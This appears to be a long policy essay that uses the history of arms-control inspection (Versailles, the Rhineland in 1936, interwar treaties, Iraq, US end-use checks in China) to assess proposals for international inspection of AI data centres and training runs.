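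On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force. A week later he brought back conscription and set a new target of 36 divisions, or 550,000 men. On 18 June Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that in effect ended the treaty's limits on the German navy. According to the historian E. M. Robertson, whom Burns and Urquidi cite, Hitler from then on tried to exaggerate German rearmament instead of hiding it.

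The risk of losing territory could still influence Germany years after the inspectors and troops had left, but it mainly affected what Hitler was willing to announce. The army more than doubled while he was waiting to regain the Saar.

### 7 March 1936

Early on 7 March 1936, nineteen German infantry battalions and a few aircraft entered the demilitarised zone. The force numbered about 20,000 men, and only three battalions crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. German diplomats had advised keeping the force small, so that the other Locarno powers would find it harder to call the move a "flagrant" breach.

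Hitler justified the move by citing a new treaty between France and the Soviet Union. According to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), he said the treaty was directed "exclusively against Germany" and had broken the Locarno Pact, and he offered to negotiate new agreements. Locarno provided for arbitration of such disputes, but his diplomats had advised against arbitration because they could have lost their excuse.

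The French and British governments were not really surprised. The Press' *Crisis in Europe* (1936), a New Zealand editorial, described months of open agitation in the old garrison towns of the Rhineland. European statesmen had tentatively discussed how they would respond when they met in London for King George V's funeral in January. In mid-February Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, suggested to the French that they negotiate away their rights in the zone while they could still get something in return. The British later complained, among other things, that Hitler had taken what they had hoped to bargain with and given nothing in exchange.

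### Why France and Britain did not act

General Gamelin, the French commander, told his government that challenging the Germans would require full mobilisation, at a cost of 30 million francs a day, and might lead to a long war. The army had no plan for a quick, limited advance. France was also in a financial crisis, with an election weeks away, and investors moved money abroad as soon as war seemed possible.

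The French also overestimated the force against them. Burns and Urquidi say this was because they routinely counted the Nazi party's paramilitary members as trained soldiers. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the government that Germany already had 840,000 men with military training, about four times the size of its army. The French had mostly correct information about these organisations but misjudged their military value.

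Britain could have sent two poorly equipped divisions after three weeks, but few people there wanted to send any. The war secretary told the German ambassador that the public did not care "two hoots" about Germans reoccupying their own territory. In a thesis on the crisis, Lukowitz (1958) found that Britain restrained the French in the talks that followed. Italy, the other guarantor of Locarno, was under League sanctions for invading Ethiopia and refused to join sanctions against Germany.

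On 19 March the League Council, meeting in London, found that Germany had breached the treaties of Versailles and Locarno. Under Locarno, such a finding was supposed to bring military help for the injured country. No delegate except the Soviet one supported even economic sanctions. Britain gave France a vague statement about French security and five days of staff talks.

For a long time the usual view was that France had missed an easy chance to stop Hitler. General Heinz Guderian told French interrogators after the war that if France had intervened, "Hitler would have fallen". Later historians are more doubtful. Schuker (1986) used French records in *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* to stress the financial and military limits on what France could do. J. T. Emmerson argued that Hitler never got on better with his generals than in 1935 and 1936, which makes a coup after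 a setback unlikely. *La remilitarisation de la Rhénanie en 1936*, a French study of those generals, adds that they had wanted the operation since late 1933 and never received an order to withdraw if France reacted.

These arguments cast more doubt on the claim that Hitler would have fallen than on the claim that France could have won. Three German battalions west of the Rhine could not have held off the French army for long, and Hitler's war minister was nervous enough to urge a withdrawal. But French leaders could not count on a German retreat, and they were not willing to start a war alone.

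The move left France in a much weaker military position. Parker calculates in *The First Capitulation* that it let Germany assemble an attack in the west about a hundred miles further forward. It also gave the German army a better line to defend, so France could no longer easily threaten to invade if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia.

If Allied troops had still been in the Rhineland, Germany could not have marched in without fighting them. But even on the original timetable, the last of them were due to leave in January 1935, fourteen months before Germany did so, unless the Allies decided that their security required a delay. Leaving early probably made more difference in 1933 and 1934, when Hitler was enlarging the army and France, with troops still in place, could have responded by refusing to withdraw them.

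Inspectors would have mattered much less in March 1936, because the German government announced the violation itself. At best, they might have given the French a more realistic count of German soldiers. Even that is uncertain, because the Control Commission's 1924 figure was probably too high.

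## When does inspection change what a government does?

Inspection deters a government from cheating when the risk of being caught and punished outweighs what it would gain. Detection alone isn't enough, because a government that expects no penalty loses little by being caught. Any account of when inspection works must also explain why several countries between the wars kept treaties that had no inspectors, and why Germany broke the most heavily inspected one.

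### A simple model

Suppose a government is deciding whether to break a treaty, and four things matter to it:

- p, the chance that inspectors detect the violation
- q, the chance that other governments punish a violation once inspectors have detected it
- G, what the government gains from violating
- L, what it loses if the others punish it

Punishment requires both steps, so its probability is pq. On average, violating is worth (1 − pq)G − pqL. If complying is worth zero, violating is worse than complying when pq is greater than G/(G + L).

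If the penalty is four times as large as the gain (G = 1 and L = 4), the threshold is 1/5.

| Chance of detection (p) | Chance of punishment once detected (q) | pq | Average result of violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | +0.55, so violating pays |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | +0.50, so violating pays |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.50, so violating does not pay |

Inspection deters violations if governments usually punish the ones inspectors find, even when inspectors miss half of them. If governments punish only one in ten of the violations they learn about, inspection would fail to deter even if inspectors found every violation.

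In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the research institute RAND, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who does not also fear consequences that outweigh the gain. Iklé later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

The model assumes that a violator keeps the whole gain if nobody punishes it, even if inspectors have caught it. It also assumes that punishment takes away the gain in addition to imposing the penalty. The second assumption is reasonable for a gun factory, which inspectors can demolish, but not for trained pilots, who still know how to fly. If the violator keeps the gain even when punished, the threshold rises to G/L, or 0.25 in the example.

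The model also assumes that the government is a single actor that knows the odds, and that nobody punishes a country that complies. The first assumption fits Weimar Germany badly, since its ministers and generals often wanted different things. Nobody can measure p or q for a real government, so the numbers are only useful for showing how the parts of the model relate to each other.

Inspection can also reduce G, the gain from evasion. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), a report on short-notice visits to suspected sites, describes verification as changing both the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader. An army that has to hide its weapons can't train with them openly or produce them in bulk. If hiding halves the gain in the example, the threshold falls from 0.2 to about 0.11. The German army's forbidden work in the 1920s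 was small and awkward partly because it had to be hidden, even though the Allies seldom punished it.

### Punishing is costly too

In the model q is just a number, but in practice governments choose whether to punish, and punishing usually hurts their own interests too. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", quoted and summarised in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé argued that a country planning to cheat will think about how to escape the penalty as well as how to avoid detection. It may expect to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" whatever the others do. The injured country may not want to endanger its long-term policies over a violation that has already happened. Iklé did not expect public opinion to make up for this reluctance, because the public forgets quickly.

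Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures bring the military situation back to where it would have been without the treaty. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. If the response is purely restorative, L is zero in the model and the threshold is 1. A government then gains by violating unless punishment is certain, and even then it loses nothing by trying. Iklé described the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter violations, other countries had to show that they would accept a "double sacrifice", by spending more on defence and by risking a sharper arms race.

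In the model, threatening a harsher punishment (a larger L) lowers the threshold, but it can also lower q, because governments hesitate to carry out a drastic threat over a modest violation. Burns and Urquidi think this happened under the Treaty of Versailles. Some of the Allies, especially Britain, often thought occupation was too harsh a punishment for the violations, and they increasingly ignored the sanctions.

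A harsher penalty can deter less if governments are reluctant to impose it. In the example, raising the penalty L from 4 to 9 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1. But if that makes governments so reluctant that q falls from 0.6 to 0.1, then with p at 0.5 the chance of punishment falls from 0.30 to 0.05. This is below the new threshold, so the harsher penalty fails to deter where the milder one succeeded. Keeping troops in Cologne was a milder measure than marching into the Ruhr, but Britain was willing to take part in it.

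Punishing a violation is harder still when many countries have to agree. Roberts points out that a violation of a multilateral treaty may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's. Some governments may also dispute the evidence because that is more convenient than acting on it. Still, penalties sometimes work. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted.

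### Choosing when to inspect

The chance of detection also varies with where and when inspectors go and with what the inspected party expects them to do. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed this as a game at RAND in 1962, beginning a line of research on what are now called inspection games.

In a simple example, an inspector can make one visit in two months. The inspected party can commit one violation, in either month, and knows whether the inspector has already used the visit. The inspector scores +1 if the visit catches a violation, −1 if a violation goes uncaught, and 0 if there is no violation. The inspected party gets the opposite score.

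If the inspector always visits in the first month, the party waits until the second to violate, and the inspector scores −1 every time. The inspector does best to visit in the first month with a probability of one third and otherwise save the visit. The party's best reply is to violate in the first month, also with a probability of one third. If it complies in the first month, it violates in the second only if the inspector has no visit left.

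The inspector's average score is now −1/3. The inspector catches a violation only one time in nine and misses one four times in nine. In the remaining four, there is no violation, because the party complied in the first month and was then certain to be visited in the second. Most of the benefit therefore comes from visits that turn up no violation, so counting only the violations inspectors catch would badly underestimate what they achieve.

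Michael Maschler showed in 1966, using a modified inspection game, that an inspector can sometimes do better by announcing the odds of a visit, as long as the dates stay secret and the other side believes the announcement.

All this depends on inspectors being able to arrive when they choose, and the German liaison officers took much of that choice away. In a 1985 book on verification for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Allan Krass assumed as an axiom that no state would ever knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Partly for this reason, he thought on-site inspection was "vastly overrated", and he considered routine checks at facilities the country itself had declared the most promising kind.

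That goes a little too far. Allied inspectors did find violations on German soil, including the gun-barrel castings at Wittenau, and a government may not know everything its army or firms are hiding. But Krass's point still means that p tends to be lowest at the sites that matter most, unless refusing a visit has consequences of its own.

### When complying does not end the pressure

A penalty deters a government only if the government can avoid it by complying. The basic model assumes that it always can. If there is instead a chance f that other governments punish a country that has complied, complying is the better choice only when pq is greater than (G + fL)/(G + L).

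With G = 1 and L = 4 as before, an f of 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.2 to 0.28, and an f of 0.2 raises it to 0.36. The inspectors who deterred with a pq of 0.30 would still barely deter in the first case but would fail in the second. If punishment is equally likely whether or not the country complies, no penalty, however large, can deter it.

Iraq in 2002 and 2003 is probably the best-known case of this problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place in the meantime. In 1998 the United States made it official policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein's government. UN inspectors left Iraq that December.

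In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, while American forces gathered in the Gulf. Inspectors returned before the end of the month. They found no stockpiles of forbidden weapons, and in March 2003 they were supervising Iraq's destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. The American-led search after the invasion found no stockpiles either.

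The threat of force was effective at getting inspectors into Iraq. But the Iraqi government had reason to doubt that full cooperation would save it, since the United States wanted to remove it as well as disarm it. Iraq also could not easily prove that it had destroyed its old weapons, partly because it had lied about them for years. Both problems made f high. They may not fully explain Iraq's grudging cooperation, because Saddam also wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons.

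Germany had a much milder version of the same complaint after the general inspection of 1924, which it had accepted under a deadline and a promise. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research group, asks whether inducements and penalties worked better together in response to past violations than either would have alone. In the model they are hard to separate, because the promise to stop the pressure makes the threat effective.

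### The evidence from other interwar treaties

The strongest evidence against relying on inspection comes from treaties other than Versailles. Burns and Urquidi compared the main arms agreements of 1918 to 1939 and found no "meaningful relationship between supervision and compliance". More inspection appeared to go with more violations. They concluded that compliance depended on how a treaty came about, since countries broke the terms that others had imposed on them and mostly kept the ones they had negotiated.

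| Agreement | Origin | Supervision | Record according to Burns and Urquidi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 | Imposed | Army, naval and air commissions | Many violations |
| Soviet-Finnish treaty, 1920 | Negotiated | None | No violations found, though the Soviet Union attacked Finland in 1939 |
| Åland Islands, 1921 | Negotiated | Complaints to the League Council | No violations found |
| Washington and London naval treaties, 1922 and 1930 | Negotiated | None, apart from naval attachés | No violations found, until Japan ended the system |
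| Turkish Straits, 1923 | Between the two | A commission with limited powers, on which Turkey sat | No violations found, and revised by agreement in 1936 |
| Submarine rules, 1936 | Negotiated | None | Abandoned in wartime |

The treaties with inspectors differed from the others in several ways that also affect compliance, so this challenge to the model, though serious, is weaker than it looks.

The victors chose where to put inspectors. Burns and Urquidi explain that only France and its eastern European allies were keen on formal supervision. France had a lot of influence at Versailles and much less in the naval talks, so the imposed treaty got inspectors and the naval treaties relied on good faith. The Allies sent officers to Germany because nobody trusted it to disarm willingly. Since inspectors went where compliance was least expected, worse compliance there doesn't show that inspection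 is ineffective.

Inspectors also find violations that would otherwise go unrecorded. The uninspected treaties may appear to have been kept partly because nobody had the right to check. The battleship *Bismarck*, which Germany had declared at 35,000 tons, displaced about 41,000. Yet Burns and Urquidi thought the evidence did not support the charge that Germany had built oversized warships in breach of its 1935 naval pact with Britain. An inspector with access to the shipyard might well have noticed the discrepancy.

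The negotiated treaties also often required less. The American navy was below its treaty limits for years, so the United States could comply without giving anything up. The 1935 pact limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, a size Germany would have needed many years to reach. In the model, G, the gain from a violation, was close to zero in these cases, so neither inspectors nor threats were needed to prevent one. When G rose, the treaties did not last. Japan gave up naval limits once its leaders wanted an empire, and the United States dropped the submarine rules on its first day of war with Japan.

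The distinction between imposed and negotiated treaties has the same weakness. Victors impose terms on countries that would never have agreed to them, and those countries have the most to gain from breaking them. So a treaty's origin may matter partly as a sign of how large G is. It may well have its own effect too, since Germans of nearly every party resented terms they had no part in writing.

A better comparison would follow one country under different conditions. Germany offers two such comparisons, both imperfect. The first is Carroll's finding about rearmament after 1927, which supports Burns and Urquidi, but the inspectors were doing little by the time they left.

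The other comparison is with the armistice of November 1918, which was also imposed. Germany failed to hand over all the weapons and transport it owed, and in 1919 its sailors sank the fleet that the Allies had interned. But the Allies still had overwhelming armies in the field, and Burns and Urquidi report that Germany eventually corrected the more significant violations. In the 1920s the Allies had far more inspectors, but their threats were much less credible, and Germany held out for years on the demands it disliked most. This fits the model well, though handing over guns after a defeat is also simpler than disbanding a reserve of trained men.

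Turkey had also signed an armistice, and it rearmed to drive out what it considered an invasion. The Allies were strong enough to stop it but unwilling to do so. Their capacity to punish did not deter Turkey, because q also depends on willingness.

### Reassurance

Inspection can also matter when nobody is cheating. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, says that it detects violations, deters them through fear of reprisals, and reassures each side that the other is complying. The model covers detection and deterrence. Reassurance matters when a government is willing to keep a treaty as long as the others do.

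Inspecting the Pacific islands that Japan governed after the First World War might have changed American policy more than Japanese behaviour. The Washington treaty barred Japan from fortifying the islands, but no naval observers and only a few civilians could visit, and American officers became convinced that Japan was secretly building bases there. According to Burns and Urquidi, Japanese records do not support this, but the suspicion helped persuade American officials that Japan would honour no treaty. The officers had at first scorned inspection, but by the 1930s they wanted more of it.

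A country that admits inspectors to reassure others gives up some of its secrecy. Finkelstein notes that Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did, so opening Soviet sites would have harmed Moscow even if it was complying fully. As with the German army's files, this makes it hard to decide how to treat a refusal.

### End-use checks in China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began penalising refusals directly. The case is useful because the country and the inspecting agency stayed the same while the penalty changed.

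The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of American goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Its officers carry out end-use checks, in which they visit foreign buyers to confirm that the buyers are genuine and still have the goods. In China they need the government's help to do this. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at the department, told Congress that China had not allowed any checks for more than two years before the new policy (Axelrod 2023, *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*).

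A company on the BIS Unverified List can still buy American goods, but its suppliers lose their licence exemptions and must file extra paperwork. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for the goods named in its entry, and BIS may refuse nearly all applications. Under the policy of 7 October 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to let a requested check go ahead. After that, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a completed check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

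The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the rules in *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), which makes a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" a ground for putting a company on the Entity List, even if the company itself has done nothing wrong. In the model, this removes most of the detection problem, because BIS knows when it has asked for a visit and has not been given one, even though it may not know what a Chinese factory is doing with its lasers.

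| Date | What BIS did |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List and took 9 off |
| 16 December 2022 | Took 26 Chinese parties off the list after verifying them, and moved 9 Russian parties to the Entity List |
| August 2023 | Took another 27 Chinese parties off after successful checks |
| December 2023 | Put 13 more Chinese parties on the Unverified List |

China's behaviour changed quickly. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that within two months Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese commerce ministry. Axelrod counted more than 130 completed checks in China in the first year. Companies that passed came off the list promptly, so the Chinese government could see that cooperating ended the pressure.

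Russia did not give way. BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List in December 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022), and by January 2024 it had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List (Kurland, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024). Russia and China probably differed in L. The United States had already severely restricted trade with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so Russian companies had little left to lose from a listing, while Chinese companies still had a lot of American trade to protect.

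Axelrod and Kurland were describing their own programme, and the change in China may have had other causes. The October rule that introduced the penalty also removed nine Chinese parties because BIS had been able to verify them. Either some checks had gone ahead earlier in 2022, or BIS had verified the parties another way. Covid restrictions were in force for most of the period without checks and may have prevented some, but China began to lift the restrictions only in December, too late to explain most of the checks behind that month's removals. In the Global Times, a state newspaper, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman instead attributed the later removals to communication "on the basis of mutual respect".

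The timing still makes the policy the most likely main cause. China had allowed few or no checks for two years, then allowed enough for 26 removals within ten weeks of the new rule.

China granted inspectors access, but on limited terms. A report published in December 2023 by Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that BIS still could not carry out meaningful checks there. According to a legal summary of that report, *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, every visit needed Beijing's approval and had to take place within 180 days of shipment. In other countries, American officers had up to five years. A Chinese company could therefore wait six months and then pass its equipment to the army with little fear of a visit. The figures show that a credible penalty gained inspectors access, but nobody has shown that less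 American technology reached the Chinese military as a result.

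## What access would inspectors of AI compute have?

Under the most detailed proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would have continuous access to every declared data centre, but either government could veto a visit to a suspected site. Existing law gives officials much less access. The European Union can demand documents and test AI models, but its powers over models don't include a right to enter the buildings where companies train them.

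### Which sites would countries have to declare?

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared site. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, while smaller clusters might have to move. Each country would also submit a register of the chips, listing their location, type, number and network connections, as well as serial numbers where it had them, and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone planning to move chips would need approval from the agreement's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, and the country would have to give 14 days' notice.

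Some clauses are meant only to keep inspection manageable. For example, inspectors might need to be able to reach any site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate could require it to merge sites.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover clusters that a small company could afford. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find an undeclared site with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find the smallest clusters, inspectors would therefore depend heavily on the host country's own police, sales records and reporting laws, which is a weakness if the host government is cheating.

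Other researchers differ on which computing inspectors would cover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only uses of thousands of chips over several months, which would exempt smaller users. Inspectors would still look for hidden data centres and for large collections of chips spread over many places. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes that developers can split training across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors would have to cover small data centres too.

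Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, starts from training runs instead of buildings. In his example, the United States and China must declare any run above a set size in advance, but may then carry it out under monitoring. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. This agreement would be weaker than a compute limit because it would give each side only a warning of what the other is doing, but that may make it easier to reach.

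### Who would inspect, and how often?

Past treaties have mainly used inspectors from the other parties or from an international organisation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties among many countries used an international organisation's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties.

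They recommend a new international organisation for AI. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and governments would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Past treaties only partly support this, because even among those with many members, slightly fewer than half used international inspectors.

Scher and colleagues combine the two models. Their proposed agreement would be open to every country and have an international inspectorate, but American and Chinese inspectors would hold the most important power. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, an inspector from each country would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The developer would have to report its training code and data, and the inspectors would check that the code used only approved techniques.

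A French or Indian laboratory would need permission from the American and Chinese governments, while France and India would have no matching power over American or Chinese laboratories. For most members, this would resemble mutual inspection less than it would the Control Commission, whose officers came from the victorious powers. The reason for the arrangement is that the United States and China lead in AI, and neither is likely to accept anyone else's word about the other.

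Researchers from the two countries have been more cautious when writing together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They conclude that finding arrangements both sides can accept will take more research, more testing, and more contact with public authorities and companies.

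National regulators could also start alone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that auditors of the largest data centres first receive anonymised reports on how much the chips are used. Regulators might later visit to check that the hardware matched the reports and that nobody had tampered with it. An international agency would try out its own inspections only after that. This would be slower, but companies would get used to inspectors from their own government first.

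The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for continuous checks at declared sites, using some mix of resident inspectors, cameras and measuring equipment. If the inspectorate could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. The draft's explicit provision for continuous checks avoids an argument the Allies had over Krupp, where Germany claimed that the right to visit a factory did not include a right to stay there.

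Harack and colleagues doubt that people could do most of this work, because the world already has millions of AI chips. They see three sensible uses for physical inspection:

- a full check of a data centre's hardware at the start
- later checks of small parts of it, after maintenance or when the other side raises a concern
- random visits, if some checks on the chips can only be done on site

Equipment would monitor sites between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The Control Commission averaged roughly 10,000 visits a year in Germany alone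 and had no cameras or electronic seals to leave behind.

Recruiting inspectors could be harder than in other fields. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while a senior engineer working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors who approve training code would probably need that engineer's skills, though those who count chips wouldn't.

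The main proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What countries declare | Who checks | Routine checks | Suspected violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, and training runs above 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, with an international inspectorate | Continuous, on site | Challenge inspection if the United States and China agree |
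| Baker and colleagues | Uses of thousands of chips for months | Monitoring devices that both sides have vetted, plus people | Continuous, mostly by device | Intelligence, whistleblowers and staff interviews |
| Harack and colleagues | Potentially small data centres as well as large ones | The parties, with a jointly guarded data centre for sensitive tests | One full hardware check, then spot checks | Challenge inspection at the other side's request |
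| Daley | Training runs above a set size | A secretariat that both countries govern | Review of tamper-evident records | Managed access when the evidence suggests a breach |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | No threshold proposed | A new international organisation | Continuous remote monitoring, with visits to the most important sites | Visits on request or after an automatic trigger |

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

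A government may want to keep inspectors out even if it is complying, because access that lets a rival confirm compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the rival could exploit in a later crisis or war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained this problem in their 2020 article "Why Arms Control Is So Rare". An agreement needs enough access to reveal cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the two sides reach no agreement even though both might have preferred one.

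Harack and colleagues, who build on this argument, think the problem is worst when the information is very sensitive and inspectors can't avoid learning more than they need. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services protected him. The problem is smaller if the rival's spies already know what the inspectors might see.

Letting inspectors walk through a data centre is fairly safe, because they would see roughly what they came to check. According to Harack and colleagues, this would include the building's layout, the hardware and how it is connected. The main exception is location. Armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all of them are, and the register proposed by Scher and colleagues would list those locations. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from sensitive military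 equipment, so that inspectors have less reason to go near it.

A walk through a data center reveals little about what the chips are computing. To find out, inspectors may need to examine the training code, the data or the model itself, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. A rival that copied the finished model, for example, would not need to train its own. The access that is easiest for a company to grant is therefore the least useful for checking whether it is keeping to a limit on training.

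Managed access is meant to get around this by restricting what inspectors see. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the vehicles that came out. They could weigh large vehicles and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. This worked because a missile is big and has to leave through a gate, whereas a finished AI model is a file that can be sent out over a network or used inside the building.

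The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors read training data under supervision but not take away data or storage devices. Sites important to national security could have more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners. That concession may be necessary to get armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept the agreement, but a government planning a forbidden training run could hide it in a building it called sensitive. The draft leaves the inspectorate and the two leading governments to settle how such sites are inspected.

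Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, probably in a third country, that both sides would build and guard together. It would work in four steps:

1. While training a model, the developer's computers produce a short code calculated from the data they are using. The code does not reveal the data, but different data would give a different code.
2. The developer later sends the actual data to the neutral data centre.
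3. Computers there recalculate the code to confirm that this is the same data.
4. They run tests that both sides have agreed on and release only the results.

If the results were unclear, human assessors could examine the material inside the centre and report only whether it was compliant. Because the assessors would remember what they had read, Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from working for governments or major AI companies for some years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

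The host country could seize the neutral centre, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. The centre would also be an extremely attractive target for spies because it would hold secrets from both sides.

Daley argues that better technology could worsen the conflict between proving compliance and protecting secrets. Improved AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also helps them infer other things from the same records. For example, power data collected to show that a company had not started a large training run might also reveal when it was preparing a new product. If governments respond by sharing less, they leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access.

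Better analysis can also make agreement easier, because it lets inspectors detect a violation from less information, so governments could share less in the first place. Whether it does depends on whether the access needed to catch a violation shrinks faster than the access that is safe to give. Tools that answer one narrow question and then delete the data would help. Handing raw records to a rival's intelligence agency would make agreement harder, and Scher and colleagues would require the inspectorate to pass everything it received to both the US and Chinese governments.

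Even with good technology, governments must decide how much doubt to accept. Daley gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

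### Who could demand a visit to a suspected site?

Continuous monitoring of declared sites is little use against secret ones, so Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections. A country with a concern would normally first raise it with the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If that failed, the country could ask the agreement's Executive Council to order an inspection. The host would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

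During those 24 hours, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This would make it hard to remove racks of chips, but the operator could still stop a training run and delete the records. Both the inspected country and the requesting country would have to approve the inspectors, who would come from lists prepared in advance. No country would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

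The biggest obstacle to access is the voting rule of the Executive Council, which would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could order an inspection only if both agreed. Either could therefore block a visit to a site on its own territory. In the dispute over Cologne, by contrast, disagreement among the Allies kept the penalty against Germany in place.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has nearly the opposite rule. Any member can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's Executive Council vote to stop it. Yet no member requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The League of Nations could have ordered an investigation in Germany by majority vote but never did. An easier voting rule is probably not enough to ensure that inspections happen.

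Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to request these inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. A request is a public accusation, which can damage relations before anyone knows whether it is true. If the visit finds nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused looks innocent, even if it moved the evidence beforehand. The accused may also suspect that the accuser wants to see something unrelated to the accusation, and Harack and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the procedure in this way.

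A violator that expects nobody to risk making an accusation has little reason to fear an unused inspection power. Such a power might still deter some violations, though, and governments sometimes settle their suspicions privately.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering inspections automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with records that companies volunteered. If the data showed a large enough anomaly, inspectors could visit. Governments would negotiate the trigger in advance, before they knew whose data centre it would affect. The visit would look more like routine procedure than an accusation.

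Triggers would produce false alarms, however. If the network monitored 2,000 sites and one in a hundred showed a harmless anomaly each month, inspectors would have to make 240 unnecessary visits a year. If most of the sites were in the United States and China, that would far exceed the limit of 20 per country proposed by Scher and colleagues. A less sensitive trigger would mean fewer visits but leave more room to cheat, especially for a government that knew the threshold. Some of the data would also come from the countries and companies under inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave setting the triggers to future work.

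Even after a trigger for inspection is met, the host government could refuse entry or delay the inspectors, as German liaison officers did in the 1920s. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so inspectors would not need to prove what was inside.

### What access exists now?

The European Union has the strongest existing powers. Its AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could investigate and punish violations only from 2 August 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Providers have until 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance (Agence Europe, *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*).

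The Commission acts through its AI Office. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to correct problems or reduce risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

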